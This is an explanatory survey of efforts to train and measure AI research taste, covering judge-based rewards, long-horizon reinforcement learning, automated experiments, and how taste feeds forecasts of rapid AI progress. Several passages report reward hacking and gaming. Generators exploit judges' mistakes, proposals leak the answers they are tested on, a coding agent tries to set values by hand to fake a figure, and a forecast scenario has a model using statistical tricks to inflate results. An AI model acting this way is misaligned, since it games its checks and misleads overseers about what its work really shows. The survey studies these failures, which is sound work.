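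Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge, then replaced it with several models that debate each proposal. On 177 examples labelled by experts, 85 per cent of the original judge's rewards were deserved, compared with all of the new judge's. That is a clear improvement, but they had used the same examples to compare versions of the judge, so the perfect score is probably too optimistic. A generator can also produce tricks that aren't among the 177 examples. Even a perfect judge of this kind would reward only ideas that somebody had already published.

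Gu and colleagues expected such problems and added safeguards. One model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. Another, the quality judge, deducts points for faults such as invented research gaps or an infeasible plan. They then removed parts of the system and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models whose ratings they had used for training, to compare the resulting ideas with those from the full system.

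| Part removed | Comparisons lost to the full system, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Learned taste | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

Without the quality judge, the generator was optimising a model of Terra's taste, yet Terra rejected its ideas nine times out of ten. Learned taste helped, since removing it also made the ideas worse, but general quality checks helped more. One of the two PhD researchers preferred the full system's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, by then an old model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Together that is 36 out of 60, and choosing at random would give a result at least that high about 8 per cent of the time.

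Tong and colleagues also trained a generator, using one of their citation judges as the reward. With three other language models as judges, its ideas won 81.5 per cent of comparisons with those of the same model before this training. When a language model without citation training supplied the reward instead, the figure was 73.0 per cent, so about three-quarters of the gain above 50 per cent required no information about citations. The generator may mostly have learned to write the kind of proposal that language models rate highly.

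Kale and colleagues report a similar gain, with the share of ideas that language models judged impactful rising from 31 to 52 per cent. Training the generator to imitate ideas from real papers had lowered that share to 27 per cent. This could mean that imitation made the ideas worse, or that the judges give higher ratings to a style that real papers don't have.

Carrying out the ideas would show which explanation is right, but none of these groups did this with their trained generators' ideas. Si's study shows why it is needed, since AI-written ideas lost their lead when they were carried out. A judge trained on experimental results, like the one Wen and colleagues built, would probably provide a sounder reward than one trained on citations or preferences, though training would still push a generator to exploit its mistakes. Testing a random sample of the highest-scoring ideas in experiments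 would expose those mistakes, and the failures would be valuable training examples.

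## Training on long research projects with delayed reward

In long-horizon reinforcement learning, a model runs a whole research project and receives a reward that depends on the result. It learns from its own choices rather than from recorded outcomes of choices that other people or agents made. If this works, it could teach the model experiment design, interpretation and when to give up all at once, and even problem selection if the model picks the project. But the reward comes after hours or days and doesn't show which decisions led to it.

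### One training episode

In the data-selection project, for example, the model receives the goal, the pool of text and 40 hours on one processor. It might begin by giving every language an equal share, then test a filter, find no clear gain, and spend the remaining hours on how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text. When the budget runs out, a program scores its best result on unseen text. Seven other copies of the model attempt the same project and make different choices. Training compares the eight scores and makes every decision in the above-average attempts slightly more likely and every decision in the below-average attempts slightly less likely. The updated model then starts on the next batch of projects.

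The rule behind this is called the *policy gradient*. In words:

update = average over all attempts of (attempt's score − group's average score) × (change that makes the attempt's decisions more likely)

In symbols, for *n* attempts:

g = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt *i* and r̄ is the group's average. The term π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) is the probability the model assigns to decision *t*, given everything earlier in the attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses this group comparison to train agents on data-science competitions.

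The difficulty is that every decision in an attempt gets the same weight, rᵢ − r̄. If the group averages 0.55 and one attempt scores 0.70, all the decisions in that attempt get a weight of +0.15, including those that wasted hours on the filter.

A simplified example shows how noisy this is. Suppose a project has 301 decisions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one adds a point to the score while a bad one subtracts a point. If one particular decision is good, the attempt ends above average with this probability:

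½ + ½ × (chance that the other 300 decisions cancel out exactly) = 0.50 + ½ × 0.046 = 52 per cent

So training encourages the good decision 52 per cent of the time and discourages it the other 48 per cent. With 11 decisions instead of 301, it would encourage the good decision 62 per cent of the time. On average the updates favour the good decision, but this only becomes clear over a huge number of attempts. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) calls this the "curse of the horizon". The variance of the update grows with the length of the attempt, and sparse rewards make it worse. The problem may be less severe in real projects, because a few decisions often matter far more than the rest and their effects are easier to detect.

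Interconnects' newsletter post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* discusses whether rewarding only the final result will work on tasks that take days. It could, because in mathematics and coding, where many researchers expected to need supervision of each step, rewarding the final answer worked better. But products such as OpenAI's Deep Research seem to have learned separate skills in training, and to rely on prompting and longer running times to combine them into long pieces of work. The post is slightly pessimistic, partly because the best methods in robotics don't train a system end to end this way.

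### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* places this kind of training in March 2027. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has just built a superhuman coder but finds research taste harder to train, because feedback takes longer and there is less data. The coder solves part of the problem by quickly building new training environments. The old environments supplied some processors and instructions for experiments, and graded the model as an engineer. The new ones give a thousand copies of the model a few hundred processors, an internet connection and some research challenges, and award higher scores for more impressive research.

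This is a forecast from April 2025, and it includes no experiment showing that such training works. In the companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that right answers for such tasks seem very hard to obtain. They split the 55 per cent chance that a superhuman coder would need new environments into 25 points for environments that need no more computing than the coder's did and 30 points for ones that need much more, such as large teams of agents working on big projects for what would feel like years.

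Rewarding research for being impressive can also reward research that is wrong. In the scenario, this problem appears a month later, when the model sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting.

### Estimating the result before the end

One way to reduce the noise is to train a second model, called a *critic*, to predict the final score from the work so far. Each decision then gets its own credit:

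credit = predicted final score after the decision − predicted final score before it

If the critic predicts 0.55 before the model drops its filters and 0.62 after the next result, the model gets +0.07 for dropping them, whatever goes wrong later. Taylor and Taylor point out that the critic also provides a signal before the project ends.

A critic is a second model that developers have to tune and update alongside the first, which according to *GraphHCA* (2026) takes a lot of computation for models of this size. Critics also work least well on long tasks, which is where research most needs them. According to *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), the credit that conventional critics give to single actions gets closer to random chance as tasks become longer, and it remains unstable throughout training. The paper proposes a critic that also estimates the probability of finishing the task successfully.

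*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains agents without a critic, combining credit for the whole attempt with noisier comparisons of single steps. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared, but the tests were simulated household chores and online shopping. Success on these tasks is much easier to judge than whether a half-finished research project is going well.

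Using a critic to teach taste is also somewhat circular. A critic that could reliably predict the result of a half-finished project would already have much of the judgement that the training is meant to produce. It has to learn this judgement from finished projects, which are scarce. Current models would be only a rough starting point for the critic, since they are still mediocre at predicting the results of TasteVal's experiments.

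### Branching from the same point

A developer can also save a project halfway through, with all its files and trained models, and let the agent continue from there several times. The continuations share a past, so any difference in their results must come from what happened after the split. This method, called branching, creates splits on purpose, whereas Taste-Bench looks for them in old records.

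*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that a branch takes about half as much work as a full attempt on average, because branches start partway through. Four full attempts with two branches each therefore give 12 finished attempts for the work of eight. But a branch of a 40-hour project would still take about 20 hours, so developers can run only a few. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with so few attempts in each group, the group's average becomes an unreliable standard, and it adds comparisons between groups to make the standard more stable.

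Branching helps most with late decisions. In the example with 301 decisions, if only 50 remain after the one we care about, a good choice beats the average of its group 56 per cent of the time instead of 52. At the first decision, there are no earlier decisions to share, so branching is the same as starting separate attempts. The choice of problem comes first, so branching helps least with the part of taste that is hardest to train. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) passes some of the credit from each split back to earlier decisions, but that credit still can't show whether another problem would have been better.

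### Small projects in place of large ones

Shorter projects give more feedback for the same money. In machine learning, most of the waiting comes from processing data, so *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) generated artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each, which made each step more than 13 times faster. Practice on such small tasks can carry over to ordinary projects. On past data-science competitions, models of several sizes trained this way won 20 to 67 per cent more medals than versions trained only to imitate good solutions.

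Developers can also lengthen the projects gradually. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained agents to investigate questions online over more than 75 rounds of tool use. An untrained agent given long tasks made poor use of the extra time. Lengthening the tasks in stages, after a warm-up, reduced this waste.

Neither approach solves the problem of choices whose benefits appear only at large scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change to a training method cuts a tiny model's error by 3 per cent and a large model's by 1 per cent, while another raises the tiny model's error by 1 per cent but cuts the large model's by 6 per cent. Training on small projects would reward the first change and discourage the second, although the second helps the large model far more. More attempts would only reinforce the wrong lesson, because the problem is bias rather than noise. If the biggest efficiency gains do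 come from ideas that improve with scale, as the evidence METR cites suggests, developers will have to include some large projects in training or adjust the scores for expected behaviour at scale.

### Running many more experiments

When agents can write and run the code, a company can finish many more projects and use the results as rewards. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. They used it to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas for teaching mathematics to a small language model and for pretraining a small model well in 25 minutes.

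The average idea improved, with the average score on the mathematics problem rising from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent over 40 rounds. That was still below the unmodified method's 48.0 per cent, partly because ideas that failed to run counted as zero. The best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either problem.

The model had learned to propose low-risk ideas. In the first round on the pretraining problem, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the last round 119 were. It also reasoned less before answering. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning.

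Policy-gradient training maximises average reward, which can work against taste. If a safe idea always scores 0.50 and a bold one scores 0.70 one time in ten and zero otherwise, the bold idea averages only 0.07, so training will discourage it. Yet a batch of 128 different bold ideas with these odds would almost certainly include at least one that scored 0.70, and a laboratory needs only one. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains early on.

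The same feedback was more useful without retraining. Si and colleagues showed stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the results of earlier ideas and asked for variations and new proposals. Within ten rounds, this search raised the mathematics score to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best student's score in a Stanford course that set the same problem. In pretraining, it cut the time to reach a fixed quality from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. The difference in models makes the comparison with reinforcement learning unfair, but the search shows that the results contained information the trained model didn't use.

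Automated experiments can still take a lot of computing time. Each round on the pretraining problem used 1,024 processors, so 68 rounds of 25 minutes took as much as 29,000 processor-hours for one small problem. During development, some proposals changed the small model in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the final test to prevent this and keep the scores valid.

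### Predicting results to save experiments

Yang and colleagues found that running experiments takes up most of the cost of training research agents. One processor can generate text for many agents at once, but every experiment needs its own machine. They therefore had a language model read each agent's solution and predict its score. They ran about 10 per cent of the groups for real and used those results to correct the predictions. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter agent on competitions it hadn't trained on, measured by its percentile among the human entries:

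| Training | Processor-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real experiments only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Corrected predictions | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The corrected version cost less than a third as much as real experiments and did slightly better. The analysis also explains why uncorrected predictions fall short. If the predictor consistently overrates some kind of solution, the agent learns to produce it, and further training does not remove the error. The real runs remove it only if they include enough solutions of that kind. A predictor also has the least evidence about unfamiliar methods, where good taste would matter most. The 21.6th percentile is still well below the typical human competitor.

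*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar predictor while an agent works instead of during its training. The system saves experiments by running one only when the predictor's confidence is low. It raised average performance by up to 22.1 per cent, but it doesn't change the agent's own judgement.

### A model trained to replicate papers

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested "replicate this paper" as an exercise for teaching research skills. Falck, Sabri and colleagues have since built it in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). Their study comes closest to training a model on full research tasks and then testing its choices on new ones. In each task, the model gets a published paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a processor to reproduce the finding. Few experiments fit within those limits, so the model has to decide how to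 shrink the experiment while still testing the finding.

The model, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and can delegate coding to Codex, which runs on a far larger model. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. Another copy of Codex judged each attempt three times against criteria written for that task, including whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. The judge also acted as a critic with hindsight, deciding how much each step had contributed, and training scaled each step's update accordingly. Each update used 80 attempts, and training ran for at least 461 updates, or about 37,000 attempts of up to an hour. If each attempt had taken three months, the same number would have required more than 9,000 years of running time.

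Falck and colleagues then tested Faraday on 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of them, with an average score 6 per cent above Claude's. Before training, the same model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison. Rewriting the instructions for Codex over 24 rounds didn't close the gap, so the advantage didn't come from a better prompt.

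Some of Faraday's choices look like experimental taste. One task involved a paper showing that a network could learn precise timing. When training failed, the coding agent tried to set the network's values by hand, which would have produced the right figure without showing that the network could learn. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. In another task, Faraday ran each condition five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt ran each only once. The experts in TasteVal were better than the models at this, so the habit seems to be trainable.

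However, the scores depend on a judge whose agreement with people is weak. The judge's rankings agreed with human experts' at 0.19, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The tasks were chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, so agreement may be higher on other tasks. Experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues chose cases where the judge had rated Faraday's work much higher. They caution that this result doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

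There is some evidence that the skill carries over to bigger projects. With up to eight hours and eight processors, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks. Eight tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the judge's verdicts at this scale have not been thoroughly checked against human opinion.

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may give an agent fewer ways to cheat than a fixed automatic check, because the agent can't aim at a known target. They also hid the judging criteria from Faraday. But the judge is still a language model, and generators trained against such judges have learned tricks before. According to Interconnects, the danger will probably grow with longer tasks, since training can alter many more intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect.

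None of these studies isolates research taste. Faraday received its problem from a published paper, so it didn't practise choosing problems. Its gains could also come from managing its hour better, giving Codex clearer instructions, or running out of room for text less often. The competition agents wrote their own code, so it is even harder to separate taste from implementation in their scores. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas but didn't test it on other problems.

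### By-product or direct training

The recent gains on TasteVal may come mostly from general progress rather than from any of these methods. If so, Jaffe and Sherburn say, their trend could understate future progress, because direct training might speed it up. But they don't know what the companies train on, so this is a guess.

They compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Up to the release of GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 8.8). If taste were a by-product that rose in proportion to general capability, this rate should have stayed the same. The change could mean that companies began to train on something closer to research in late 2025. It could also come from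 the measure, since the compute multiplier may grow faster near expert level anyway.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a study led by researchers at Amazon, suggests that specific experience does matter. The researchers gave models lessons from more than 2,600 past experiments and asked them to rank new ones by expected benefit. The lessons could improve the rankings more than switching models or allowing more reasoning. When the models chose which experiments to run, lessons from the same research problem raised the best improvement found by 15.8 per cent, and lessons from other problems by 11.6 per cent. Lessons from other problems gave almost three-quarters as large a gain, so much of this experience seems to apply across problems. But the models read the lessons during the study, so the gains don't show that a company's training had already supplied this experience.

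A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. A developer would train one copy of a model on coding and another on complete research projects, using the same amount of computing for each. Both copies would then direct the same fixed Coder on TasteVal's tasks. The coding copy should improve about as much as the research copy if the gains are a by-product, and less if they need direct training, even where both copies have the same general capability. Testing both on decision forks and on problems without a visible score would show whether the research copy had learned judgement or only how to raise a score it could check. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

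## What research taste does to forecasts of AI progress

Whether research taste comes as a by-product of general progress or from direct training, a forecast of AI progress needs an estimate of how fast it improves. In one prominent model, raising this rate to match TasteVal's results moves the median date for superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from mid-2030 to late 2028. If taste improves slowly enough, people could still be choosing research directions years after AI systems have taken over the coding, though progress might be fast even then.

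### Why taste matters more after the automated coder

The model is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It runs in three stages, from today to the automated coder, then to the superhuman AI researcher, and finally to superintelligence. At its centre is a simple product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments, depends on both coding labour and computing power. An automated coder ends the shortage of people to write experiments, but not the shortage of processors to run them. Suppose agents can write 10,000 experiments a month and the company can run 500. The company would gain a lot from choosing a better 500 and very little from writing 20,000. If taste doubles, the company learns twice as much from each experiment, which is worth as much as doubling throughput.

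The model puts human and AI research taste on one scale. In the December 2025 version, a researcher with better taste than 99.9 per cent of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI systems move up this scale as their effective compute grows. Nobody had yet measured how quickly AI taste improves, so the forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills.

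AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. This simplified averaging probably makes the best people look less important than they are. A research director's choices determine what everyone else works on, so one director with excellent taste can be worth more than one excellent researcher among hundreds.

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

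Better research taste leads to more efficient software, which makes AI systems more capable and further improves their taste. Two numbers determine whether this loop speeds up or dies down.

Let S be software efficiency, the capability a company gets from each unit of training compute compared with today. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. Taste doubles *m* times each time effective compute doubles. The number *β* measures diminishing returns. After each doubling of S, the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep S growing at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, the effort has to double.

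Now suppose that AI systems already do all the coding and that the company gets no new processors. Taste is then the only part of research effort that can change:

research effort ∝ taste ∝ S^m

growth rate of S ∝ research effort ÷ S^β ∝ S^(m − β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. This is a *taste-only singularity*. If m is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the last. The exact ratio is:

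length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(β − m)

With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, small differences in m soon become large:

| | m = 1.2 | m = 1.0 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Length of the fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

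Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Taken literally, the first column leads to infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which is why the word "singularity" is used. The full model includes limits on taste and on software, so growth eventually slows no matter how large m is.

Eli Lifland's median parameters in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, which fall just short of a singularity. By the formula above, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 5 per cent longer than the last. The model's documentation gives a figure of 20 per cent, but that is for doublings of research speed; the threshold for a singularity is the same on both measures. When only taste is improving, research speed doubles once for about every four doublings of software efficiency, and four increases of 5 per cent compound to about 20 per cent.

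Other forecasters use the same threshold with different symbols. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, defines a number *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* This number combines diminishing returns with the waste from many researchers working in parallel. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. In the notation used here, *r* is m divided by β.

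Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this balance from history and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that the loop is strong enough to accelerate. But the calculation measures effort by the number of human researchers, who also had more computing power every year. Some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from that additional computing power.

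### The forecasters' odds and dates

Lifland's parameters are uncertain, so the AI Futures Project ran the model many times with values drawn from a range. In December 2025, 38 per cent of Lifland's simulations had a taste-only singularity. In 17 per cent, the doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

In the model, AI can also reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, because companies buy more processors. In Lifland's simulations, the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence was 26 per cent within one year and 43 per cent within three. Lifland then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware design and manufacturing and on the wider economy, which could add computing power. Lifland also thought that companies with abundant AI labour might move to research that needs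 fewer experiments. Allowing for such factors, Lifland's median estimate of the time between the two milestones was about two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

The forecast start of the interval has moved too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress in coding agents, so these changes are weak evidence about taste.

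In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a way to date the automated coder from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The update also made takeoff, the period of rapid progress after that point, somewhat slower, because the company now has to train a model with a better algorithm before its AI systems improve, whereas in the earlier version they improved at once.

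The forecasters also revised their estimates of taste, partly because of early results from TasteVal. The first two columns of the table give their medians. The slope is how fast AI systems move up through the human range. The third column is our own rough calculation of m, with all other parameters kept at Lifland's December values.

| | Slope | Top researcher compared with median | Approximate m |
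|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.25 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.29 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 times | 0.38 |

With β at 0.315, Lifland's revised estimate is still below the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's are above it. The three colleagues share a model and have seen much the same evidence, and none of their estimates is extreme. Their estimates fall on different sides because the threshold is in the middle of the range they find plausible.

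All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so the predicted dates would be later if a government or company slowed it down.

### What TasteVal's measurement would change

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast taste improves with their own measurement. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at 15 points a year, so the substitution shortens the doubling time of taste from about 6.4 months to 3.7.

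They ran 10,000 simulations and changed nothing else:

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their measurement has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, so it doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's estimate of 8, which it replaced. The dates also depend on the recent rate continuing for years.

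Another assumption is that taste improves as fast in frontier research, where a company runs many large experiments at once, as it does on TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn's most important assumption is that problem selection, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves at the same rate as experimental taste. If it improves more slowly, their results are upper bounds.

We can see how much this matters with an invented example. Suppose that problem selection and experimental taste contribute equally, so that the growth rate of taste as a whole is the average of their growth rates:

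doublings of taste per point = ½ × (1 ÷ 4.6) + ½ × (1 ÷ points for problem selection to double)

| Problem selection doubles every | Taste as a whole doubles every |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points, as Jaffe and Sherburn assume | 4.6 points |
| 9.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 18.4 points | 7.4 points |
| never | 9.2 points |

If problem selection improves a quarter as fast as experimental taste, the result is 7.4 points, close to what Kokotajlo assumed, and nearly all of the change in the forecast disappears. If it doesn't improve at all, the forecast should be later than Kokotajlo's. The equal weights are a guess, and problem selection may well count for more than half. The evidence on problem selection is mixed and relies mostly on people's opinions of proposals, so nobody can be very confident which row is closest to the truth.

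TasteVal's results also complicate the order of the stages, because Halstead points out that Claude Opus 5 reached about expert level on TasteVal's tasks before anyone had an automated coder. Halstead sees this as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner, since human-level coding may also be nearer than it seemed. It also suggests that experimental taste won't be lacking when the automated coder arrives. The time between the automated coder and the superhuman researcher would then depend mostly on problem selection and on results that take months to judge.

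### If people go on choosing the directions

Suppose instead that taste lags badly, so that AI systems do all the implementation while people still decide what to work on. A rule from computer engineering called *Amdahl's law* gives the limit on how much faster the work can go. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

Suppose a project needs 80 hours of implementation and 20 hours of human judgement. If AI does the implementation 10 times as fast, it takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI does the implementation 1,000 times as fast, the speed-up is still just under 5, and faster implementation can't raise it above 5 because the judgement still takes 20 hours.

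But suppose AI then learns to design the experiments, a task that takes up half of those 20 hours. The remaining human work falls to 10 hours and the speed-up rises to tenfold. Each halving of the human share doubles the speed of the project, so automating the last parts adds the most speed. A partial gain in taste could therefore matter a lot once coding is no longer the bottleneck.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that progress would still compound if people only set the directions. Amdahl's law supports this up to a point. Researchers told Owen that planning took up little of their time. If planning takes 5 per cent of the time, AI systems that do everything else almost instantly would make the work 20 times as fast. AI could also help people plan better.

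A fixed speed-up doesn't create a self-sustaining loop, though, because ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency would take 24 per cent longer than the last if research effort stayed the same. If a company's software efficiency doubled every 12 months, a twentyfold increase in research effort would cut the doubling time to 18 days. The doubling time would then lengthen, returning to 12 months after about 14 more doublings. By then the company's software would be more than 10,000 times as efficient, even without a taste-only singularity.

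The twentyfold increase in research effort is the weak point in this calculation. Experiments also take processor time, and having agents write them faster doesn't make training runs finish sooner. If a shortage of processors limited the increase to a factor of two, it would produce only about three extra doublings before the pace returned to its starting point.

Amdahl's law also counts only the time that human decisions take. If the rest of a project becomes 20 times as fast, the people in charge have to make 20 times as many decisions a month. They can become a bottleneck, decide with less thought, or delegate some decisions. A company under competitive pressure may hand decisions to AI systems before the systems are good at making them, and the quality of its research could fall even as the amount rises.

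### A forecast without superhuman taste

The simpler model from METR, published in February 2026, makes much the same case with explicit numbers. It has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It makes no use of the time horizon, because small changes in how that trend continues could move the AI Futures Model's automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Research output in the simpler model is:

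research output = [human researchers ÷ (1 − f)]^α × compute^ζ

As AI systems take over a larger share *f* of the tasks, people move to the remaining tasks. At 50 per cent automation each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99 per cent it gets 100 times as many. The exponents α and ζ describe how much research gains from more labour and more compute. The share of automated tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 per cent but never reaching it.

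The median simulation passes 99 per cent automation in 2032. Most simulations have at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency by 2035 and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. The model includes neither superhuman taste nor complete automation of coding, and its author concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI without either. The author expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

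The model still depends on some improvement in taste. It counts the early kind as part of the planning involved in coding and leaves out the later kind. To reach 99 per cent automation, AI systems must take over nearly all AI research, including most decisions about direction. If choosing problems makes up 5 per cent of the tasks and AI never learns to do it, automation stops at 95 per cent.

The middle of METR's ranges gives an α of about 0.21. With that value, the labour term at 99 per cent automation is 100^0.21, or 2.6 times what it would be with no automation. At 95 per cent it is 20^0.21, or 1.9 times. Stopping at 95 per cent instead of 99 therefore reduces research output by about 29 per cent. The difference is small because most of the growth in this model comes from compute, which rises 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

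The forecast's formula lets a company make up for scarce human judgement by adding processors without limit, which makes the forecast robust to a lag in taste, perhaps too robust. The AI Futures Model treats compute and labour as slightly harder to substitute, so a shortage of either slows progress more. METR's author thinks the difference hardly affects the results, since the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over the relevant period. But neither model covers the possibility that a company with a thousand times as many processors and the same few people choosing problems would use most of the processors for work that wasn't worth doing.

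### How much depends on full automation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and describe it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further improvements directly, usually by making the next ones harder to find, and also indirectly, by making AI systems more capable of research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

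direct elasticity + (elasticity of capability to algorithms × elasticity of improvements to capability) > 1

This is a more general version of the condition for a taste-only singularity. In the AI Futures Model, the direct elasticity is 1 − β. If capability improves only taste, the term in brackets is m, so the condition is 1 − β + m > 1, or m > β again. The general version can also account for bottlenecks. As an example, Cunningham and colleagues say that a lack of taste could make human labour a bottleneck by weakening the link from capable AI systems to better algorithms.

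Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since the first coding agents appeared. They don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future, because the gain per point has been rising and reports of speed-ups are unreliable. Even after that, the acceleration might not last, because the elasticities can fall again when another input becomes scarce.

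Compute is one such input. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so its past speed doesn't show how fast it would be with a fixed number of processors. They add that limits on power, capital or economic growth could hold back compute in future.

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn have since added it to the model. Their reasoning is that an AI system with better taste gets more from each unit of experimental compute. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, then:

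gain in effective experimental compute per point = ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151

The threshold is 0.154 on the same scale, so this effect alone is almost large enough. However, it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If that share is half, taste contributes about 0.075, and the rest has to come from AI systems being better researchers in other ways.

The result then depends on γ, the return to better researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. If AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers, acceleration is self-sustaining whenever γ is above about 0.21, which covers most of that range. If a third of the spending still goes to people, γ has to be in the upper half of the range for acceleration to sustain itself. Once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget, even the highest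 estimate of γ isn't enough. The extension also assumes that the original estimate of researcher quality excluded taste. Otherwise, it would count the same gain twice.

Spending is an imperfect measure of human control, though. A company could pay ten people to choose all its research directions and spend almost its whole budget on processors and AI systems. It would look nearly fully automated in its accounts, but AI would not be directing the experiments in the sense Jaffe and Sherburn require. Whether its research accelerated would depend on how many good decisions those ten people could make in a month, which none of these models includes.
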